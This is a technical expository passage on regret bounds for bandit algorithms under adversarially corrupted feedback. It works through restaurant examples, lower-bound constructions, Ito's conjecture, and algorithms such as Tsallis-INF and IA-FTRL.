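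The curve matters again if regret counts differences in the underlying scores a·θ instead of winning probabilities. On the logistic curve, a score lead of 0.4 gives a winning rate of about 60%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Hiding the second lead takes five times as many reversals per comparison, but each wrong pick loses 12.5 times as much. With ten restaurants and C = 100, the forced loss rises from about 1,820 to 4,560.

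Di and Gu cite a 2025 paper by Di and colleagues that extends the weights of He and colleagues to dueling bandits. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm* suggests future work on a related problem, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's preferences) when an adversary reverses some of the preferences during training. The work it cites on robust preference learning mostly assumes random labelling errors, sparse disturbances or a fixed dataset. In online training, the learner's choices determine which comparisons it sees next, so a reversed label can distort later data as well as the current estimate.

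## Can a lower bound be stated for one particular instance?

Nearly all lower bounds for corrupted feedback show that every learner does badly on at least one instance in a family. Suppose a platform's best restaurant satisfies 60% of its guests and the nine others satisfy 50%. The platform would rather know how much a rival can make it lose on these ten restaurants by corrupting the feedback. The classical bound for consistent learners applies to a particular instance like this one when there is no corruption, but it is not obvious what form such a bound could take when there is.

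As with clean feedback, a lower bound for a single instance needs an assumption that excludes learners such as the one that always picks arm 1. That learner has no clean-reward regret if arm 1 is the best. If the adversary moves first and C is below ΔT/2, the learner has no corrupted-reward regret either, because the budget is too small to make another arm better over the whole horizon. The alternative is to compare several instances that look the same to the learner, but this shows only that the learner has high regret on at least one of them.

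### Why the limit of large T hides corruption

Requiring consistency rules out the learner that always picks arm 1, but the classical bound for consistent learners holds in the limit of large T. If C is fixed as T grows, the corruption term stays constant while the rest of the bound grows with log T.

In the restaurant example, each inferior restaurant adds at least about 4.9 ln T to the clean regret, so all nine add at least about 44 ln T. A rival that sees each choice and has a budget of 100 can force a loss of about 450, averaged over which restaurant is best. After a million rounds, the clean term is about 609, so corruption contributes more than 40% of the sum. Its share falls to 1% only when T has 439 digits. For that share not to vanish as T grows, the budget C has to grow at least as fast as log T.

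### Adding log T/Δ to KC

For corruption after the choice, Wang and colleagues give a combined lower bound for consistent learners of roughly Σₐ log T/Δ(a) + KC. The formal version is

lim inf (R̄ − ξKC)/log T ≥ Σₐ 1/(2Δ(a)) as T → ∞,

where ξ is a positive constant. If C is fixed, ξKC/log T tends to zero, and the statement reduces to half of the clean bound from which the proof starts.

The inequality would be more informative if C grew with T, but the proof does not support it in that case. The proof adds the classical bound to the KC bound and halves the sum. These bounds cannot simply be added because they apply to different instances. The classical bound holds on each noisy instance separately, while the KC bound holds on at least one of K noise-free instances, which the proof selects based on which arms the learner neglects.

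A simple learner illustrates the problem. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 0.1, the others give 0, and C = 100. The learner knows all this except which arm is good. It tries the arms in numerical order and picks each one just over 1,000 times, because the adversary can reduce the good arm's reward to 0 for at most 1,000 picks. Once it sees a reward of 0.1, it picks that arm from then on.

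| Good arm | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 |
| 10 | 900 |
| Average over all ten | 450 |

The average equals the lower bound of (K − 1)C/2, but no bound proportional to KC holds when arm 1 is the good one. This learner is still consistent within the family, because it never loses more than about 900, however large T is.

The noise-free instances also lack the log T/Δ part. A long run of zeros is strong evidence that an arm is not a coin that pays 1 with probability 0.1. For an arm that always pays 0, with a gap of 0.1, the classical bound is only about 0.95 ln T, even if the learner has to allow for every reward distribution between 0 and 1. A coefficient of 1/(2Δ) would give 5 ln T.

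A weaker statement holds if the rewards are coin flips instead of fixed values. For every consistent learner, if T is large enough, there is at least one ordering of the ten restaurants on which the adversary can force a loss of the order of the sum of the classical bound and the KC bound. This follows because the classical bound holds on every ordering, the KC bound holds on at least one, and the larger of the two terms is at least half their sum. The statement fixes the gaps in advance but not the position of the best arm. Wang and colleagues' minimax bound of order √(KT) + KC is likewise sound because it is not a statement about an individual instance.

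### Learners that favour no arm

The learner in the table has a loss of 0 because it favours arm 1. Many algorithms, including Tsallis-INF, favour no arm, so renumbering the arms only renumbers their picks. For these algorithms, a corruption bound does hold on each instance.

Suppose rewards are yes/no and the adversary moves first. Its budget lets it make the best arm look exactly like the second best for C/Δ rounds. A learner that favours neither arm picks the two equally often on average in those rounds, so the best arm gets at most half of the picks. Every other pick loses at least Δ, so the total loss is at least C/2. This bound is non-asymptotic and holds for every set of success rates whose smallest gap is at least C/T. If the adversary sees the choice and all inferior arms are equally good, symmetry also turns the average loss of (K − 1)C/2 across instances into a loss on each one.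 When regret is measured in clean rewards, the order of the corruption term can therefore be specific to an instance, provided the learner treats the arms symmetrically.

Consistency alone gives a different kind of bound when the adversary sees the choice and the learner does not know C. In any instance with yes/no rewards where the second-best arm sometimes succeeds, the adversary can make the best arm look slightly worse than the second best whenever the learner picks it. For any α > 0, a consistent learner then picks the best arm fewer than T^α times once T is large, so a budget of T^α is enough to make the loss approach ΔT.

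This bound does not require a family of hard instances. For a learner whose regret matches the classical bound, the required corruption budget is only of order log T. The argument does not apply to a learner that knows C, because consistency restricts its behaviour only on clean feedback.

### The logarithm that Ito expected

With corrupted rewards, the best bounds depend on the gap, but they describe the worst instance with a given gap. Suppose there are K arms and all inferior arms have the same gap Δ. Ito's attack shrinks this gap to its most harmful size and forces regret of order K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), where C is the amount of corruption. The Tsallis-INF guarantee over T rounds has K log T in place of K. Ito conjectured that the lower bound could be raised for consistent learners and that the Tsallis-INF guarantee is tight up to a constant.

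For C = 0, the classical bound supplies the missing logarithm. The logarithm under the square root is more doubtful. The conjecture cannot hold for every budget C, because √(CK log T/Δ) exceeds √(KT) once C is above ΔT/log T, and the regret of Tsallis-INF is never more than order √(KT). Masoudian and Seldin's smaller logarithm, log(ΔT/C), also suggests that the conjecture fails for large C, since it shrinks to a constant as C approaches ΔT. If C grows as T^a for a fixed a < 1, however, log(ΔT/C) is still of order log T.

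Ito's attack cannot produce the extra logarithm, even against consistent learners. The attack lasts C/Δ rounds, and Tsallis-INF does not need to know the horizon, so its worst-case guarantee applies to those rounds alone. Its regret during the attack is therefore at most of order √(KC/Δ), without a logarithm. A proof of the conjecture would need either large regret after the attack or an attack spread over many time scales.

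### Arms at unequal distances

Ito's hard instances have one good arm and K − 1 equally inferior ones. For unequal gaps, the guarantee for Tsallis-INF contains the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the inferior arms:

Σₐ log T/Δ(a) + √(C · Σₐ log T/Δ(a)).

Suppose the best of ten restaurants satisfies 60% of guests, one satisfies 59%, and eight satisfy 50%. The sum of 1/Δ(a) is 100 + 80 = 180. If all nine inferior restaurants satisfied 59%, the sum would be 900. With a corruption budget of 1,000, and leaving out constants and log T, the corruption term is √(1,000 · 180), or about 424, in the first case and about 949 in the second. A lower bound proved for the second case does not apply to the first.

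An extension of Ito's attack covers most of this difference. Number the inferior arms so that Δ₁ ≤ Δ₂ ≤ …, and choose some m. The adversary moves the m closest arms to just below the best one. If we measure corruption by the shift in mean rewards, as Ito does, this costs at most about Δₘ per round, since only the largest change in each round counts. The budget lasts about C/Δₘ rounds. During that time the learner has to find the best of m + 1 nearly equal arms, and on at least one ordering of the arms it loses at least about

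√(m · C/Δₘ).

The attack requires a budget between m/Δₘ and ΔₘT. In the example, the lower bound is 316 for m = 1 and 300 for m = 9, while the upper bound is 424.

These two expressions are always close. Let M be the largest value of m/Δₘ. Then 1/Δₘ is at most M/m for every m, so the sum of all the 1/Δₘ is at most M · (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), or about M · ln K for large K. For ten arms the sum is at most 2.83 times M, so the corruption terms differ by a factor of at most 1.7, apart from constants and log T. The discrepancy due to unequal gaps is therefore much smaller than the estimate obtained by replacing every gap with the smallest. As before, the bound is for a fixed set of gaps, without specifying which arm has which gap.

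### The cost of acquiring information

When arms share features, the gaps alone no longer determine how hard the problem is without corruption. A learner may be able to distinguish two arms by picking a third, or by picking only the best arm, which adds no regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári determined exactly how much regret is needed to distinguish the arms when feedback is clean. Zhao and Tan call this quantity the information-acquisition complexity, c*, and ask whether it also determines how much harm corruption does.

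Let nₐ be the number of times the learner picks arm a per unit of ln T, and let H = Σₐ nₐ aaᵀ, where a also stands for the arm's list of features. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, aᵀH⁻¹a is the variance of the estimated mean reward of arm a. The complexity c* is the lowest possible value of

Σₐ nₐ Δ(a), subject to aᵀH⁻¹a ≤ Δ(a)²/2 for every inferior arm a.

The constraint requires enough information to rule out each inferior arm, and the sum is the regret from collecting that information. Pulling the best arm adds information without adding regret, since its gap is zero. With a finite number of arms, every consistent learner has clean regret of at least about c* ln T as T grows, and some algorithm attains this rate.

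For separate arms, H is diagonal and aᵀH⁻¹a is 1/nₐ. The constraint becomes nₐ ≥ 2/Δ(a)², so c* is the sum of 2/Δ(a), which is the classical bound for normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

### Two opposite arms

Zhao and Tan's simplest example has two arms, with features 1 and −1, and a single weight θ that is either Δ/2 or −Δ/2. The arms are like bets for and against the same event, because the result of either bet shows how the other would have done. The learner can therefore learn everything it needs by picking only the best arm, so c* = 0.

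The adversary can nevertheless force a corrupted-reward regret of at least

(1/16) · min{√T, √(C/Δ)}

on one of the two instances, whenever C ≥ 1/Δ and T ≥ 1/Δ². Take Δ = 0.01, C = 2,500 and T = 1,000,000.

1. The attack lasts n = 2C/Δ = 500,000 rounds.
2. In each of these rounds, the adversary shrinks θ from 0.005 to 1/(8√n), or about 0.00018, and leaves its sign unchanged. This uses about 2,412 of the budget.
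3. Even after all 500,000 rounds, the average feedback has a standard error of 0.0014, eight times the remaining signal. The learner cannot reliably tell which sign θ has.
4. Wrong picks during the attack lose at least √n/16, or about 44, on one of the two instances. The simpler formula in the theorem gives 500/16, or about 31.

These numbers are less impressive when compared with the clean problem. With the same ±1 feedback and no corruption, the best rule is to follow the sign of the average so far. Summing the probability of a wrong sign over all rounds gives about 2/Δ² = 20,000 wrong picks and a loss of about 2/Δ = 200. No learner can do better on both instances. The clean loss is more than six times the lower bound of 31, even though c* is zero.

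This happens because c* measures only how fast the clean loss grows with log T, and here the loss levels off at about 200. A constant loss, like a fixed corruption budget, becomes negligible relative to log T as T grows. The lower bound exceeds 200 only when C is above roughly 100,000 and T is above roughly 10 million. Beyond that point, the bound can grow without limit while the clean loss stays at about 200.

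Corruption usually adds about √(CR) to a clean regret of R. The result also fits this pattern if R is the actual clean regret, which is of order 1/Δ, rather than c* log T. Since either arm reveals both rewards, the example is a two-option case of prediction with expert advice. Ito proved a bound for that problem with the same dependence on C and Δ, but for four or more options.

Zhao and Tan add a third arm, with its own feature and a mean reward of −½, to show that the effect does not depend on c* being exactly zero. Pulling the other two arms gives no information about this feature, so the learner has to try the third arm occasionally. The complexity c* is now 4/(1 + Δ), which is 3.96 at a gap of 0.01 and below 4 for every positive gap. The same lower bound holds. As Δ shrinks, √(C/Δ) grows without limit while √(c*C) stays below 2√C, so the corruption term cannot be of order √(c*C) in general.

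### An upper bound without log T in the corruption term

Zhao and Tan's algorithm for finitely many arms, IA-FTRL, does not know C, Δ or c*. In each round it first computes a preliminary set of pick probabilities from the estimated rewards. It then adjusts them to minimise the estimated regret of the round, subject to limits on the noise in its estimates. The limits are looser for arms that already look clearly inferior, so the algorithm spends few picks on them. If there is a single best arm, the corrupted-reward regret is at most of order

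c* log K · log T + M + √(d log K) · Δ^(−129/256) · √C,

where d is the number of features and M depends on the instance but not on T or C.

The lower bound contains Δ^(−128/256), so the two bounds differ by a factor of Δ^(−1/256) in their dependence on the gap. This factor is 1.018 at a gap of 0.01 and reaches 2 only at a gap of about 10⁻⁷⁷. The numerical constants matter far more, since the published coefficient of log T in the three-arm example is about 3 × 10¹⁷. At any realistic horizon, only the algorithm's worst-case guarantee of order √(dT log K) can be informative.

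The theorem is also relevant to Ito's conjecture, because separate arms are the special case d = K and the theorem's corruption term has no log T. The table compares the corruption terms, omitting constants, for ten separate arms with equal gaps of 0.1, a corruption budget of 1,000 and a million rounds.

| Source | Corruption term | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ito, lower bound | √(CK/Δ) | 316 |
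| *Tsallis-INF* | √(CK log T/Δ) | 1,175 |
| Masoudian and Seldin | √(CK log(ΔT/C)/Δ) | 679 |
| Zhao and Tan | √(CK log K) · Δ^(−129/256) | 484 |

If K and Δ are fixed and C grows like √T, the conjecture requires regret of order √(C log T), but IA-FTRL has regret of order √C. IA-FTRL is also consistent on instances with a single best arm. The conjecture therefore fails in this form for fixed reward distributions with corruption. Ito's bounds cover a somewhat wider class of environments, to which this theorem does not apply. The contradiction is also only asymptotic, because the new guarantee, with its published constants, does not fall below √(CK log T/Δ) until log T reaches about 900 million.

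IA-FTRL leaves the case of unequal gaps open. Its corruption term uses the smallest gap for every arm, whereas the Tsallis-INF term sums 1/Δ(a) over the arms but keeps the logarithm.

### An infinite set of arms

With infinitely many arms, there may be no smallest gap, because inferior arms can be arbitrarily close to the best one. Zhao and Tan show that the outcome depends on how quickly the gap grows with distance from the best arm. They call an instance sharp if the gap is always at least a fixed multiple of the distance. On sharp instances, their second algorithm, GIA-FTRL, has regret of order log T + √C · log C, with coefficients that depend on the instance but not on T or C.

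No such guarantee is possible if the reward is too flat around the best arm. Suppose each arm is a setting s between −¼ and ¼ with mean loss s⁴, so the best setting is s = 0. In Zhao and Tan's example, each arm has the features ½ + s and s⁴, whose weights are 0 and 1 when the feedback is clean. The adversary changes the first weight to τ or −τ in every round, which uses ¾τ of the budget per round. This tilts the loss curve and moves the best setting by (τ/4)^(1/3). At the new best setting, the corrupted loss per round is 3(τ/4)^(4/3) lower than at s = 0.

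When τ = 1/(8√T), the learner cannot reliably detect the direction of the tilt within T rounds, and the attack uses a budget of C = 3√T/32. Every learner then has regret of at least about 0.007 · T^(1/3), which is of order C^(2/3), on at least one of the two tilts. This grows faster than both log T and √C, so no learner can guarantee regret of order log T + √C on this instance for every budget and horizon.

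The constants are again small. With a million rounds, the budget is about 94 and the lower bound is 0.74. The lower bound grows faster with C when the loss curve is flatter. If the loss is s^p for an even p of at least 4, the exponent of C is (p − 2)/(p − 1), which is 8/9 for p = 10. This exponent approaches 1 as p grows, so for any fixed power of C below 1, some curve in the family rules out a guarantee of that order.

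Unlike the paper's other lower bounds for corrupted feedback, this one concerns a single clean instance. The two environments in the proof have the same true rewards and differ only in what the adversary does. The proof needs no assumption about the learner. Even a learner that always picks s = 0, the best arm in the clean rewards, has regret (about 3 in the example with a million rounds), because the corruption makes a different arm best in the corrupted rewards.

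With finitely many arms, the adversary can do this only if it has a large budget. With two arms, it must overcome a total difference of ΔT, which takes a budget of about ΔT/2 if it moves both arms. Just above that threshold, it can make either arm slightly better than the other and force regret of order √T on any learner in the given instance. Below the threshold, a learner that always picks the better arm has no regret. The flat curve has no such threshold, because some settings are so close to the best one that any positive budget can make one of them the best.

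### Why random contamination is easier

For random contamination at a fixed rate ε, Agrawal and colleagues give a lower bound with an exact constant for each instance. Their algorithm CRIMED attains this bound asymptotically for normal rewards with known variance, if the gaps between the arms' mean rewards are too large for contamination to mask.

One reason is that contamination at a fixed rate weakens the evidence from every observation, however long the learner plays. Corruption therefore changes the coefficient of log T, and its effect persists as T grows. The other reason is that Agrawal and colleagues require more of the learner. It must rarely pick inferior arms whatever the contamination, whereas ordinary consistency requires this only with clean feedback.

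No learner can keep its regret below every power of T against an adversary with a budget of εT, because the adversary can hide the best arm throughout an opening phase whose length is proportional to T. A learner can meet this requirement when the budget is fixed, but the corruption then has no effect on the limit.

A budget of c log T, with c fixed, lies between these cases. If the adversary moves first, a learner that favours no arm has clean-reward regret of at least (c/2) log T on every instance with yes/no rewards, for large enough T. The clean-reward regret of Tsallis-INF is at most of order (c + Σₐ 1/Δ(a)) · log T. Corruption therefore appears in the coefficient of log T, as it does under random contamination, but these bounds determine the coefficient only up to a constant factor.
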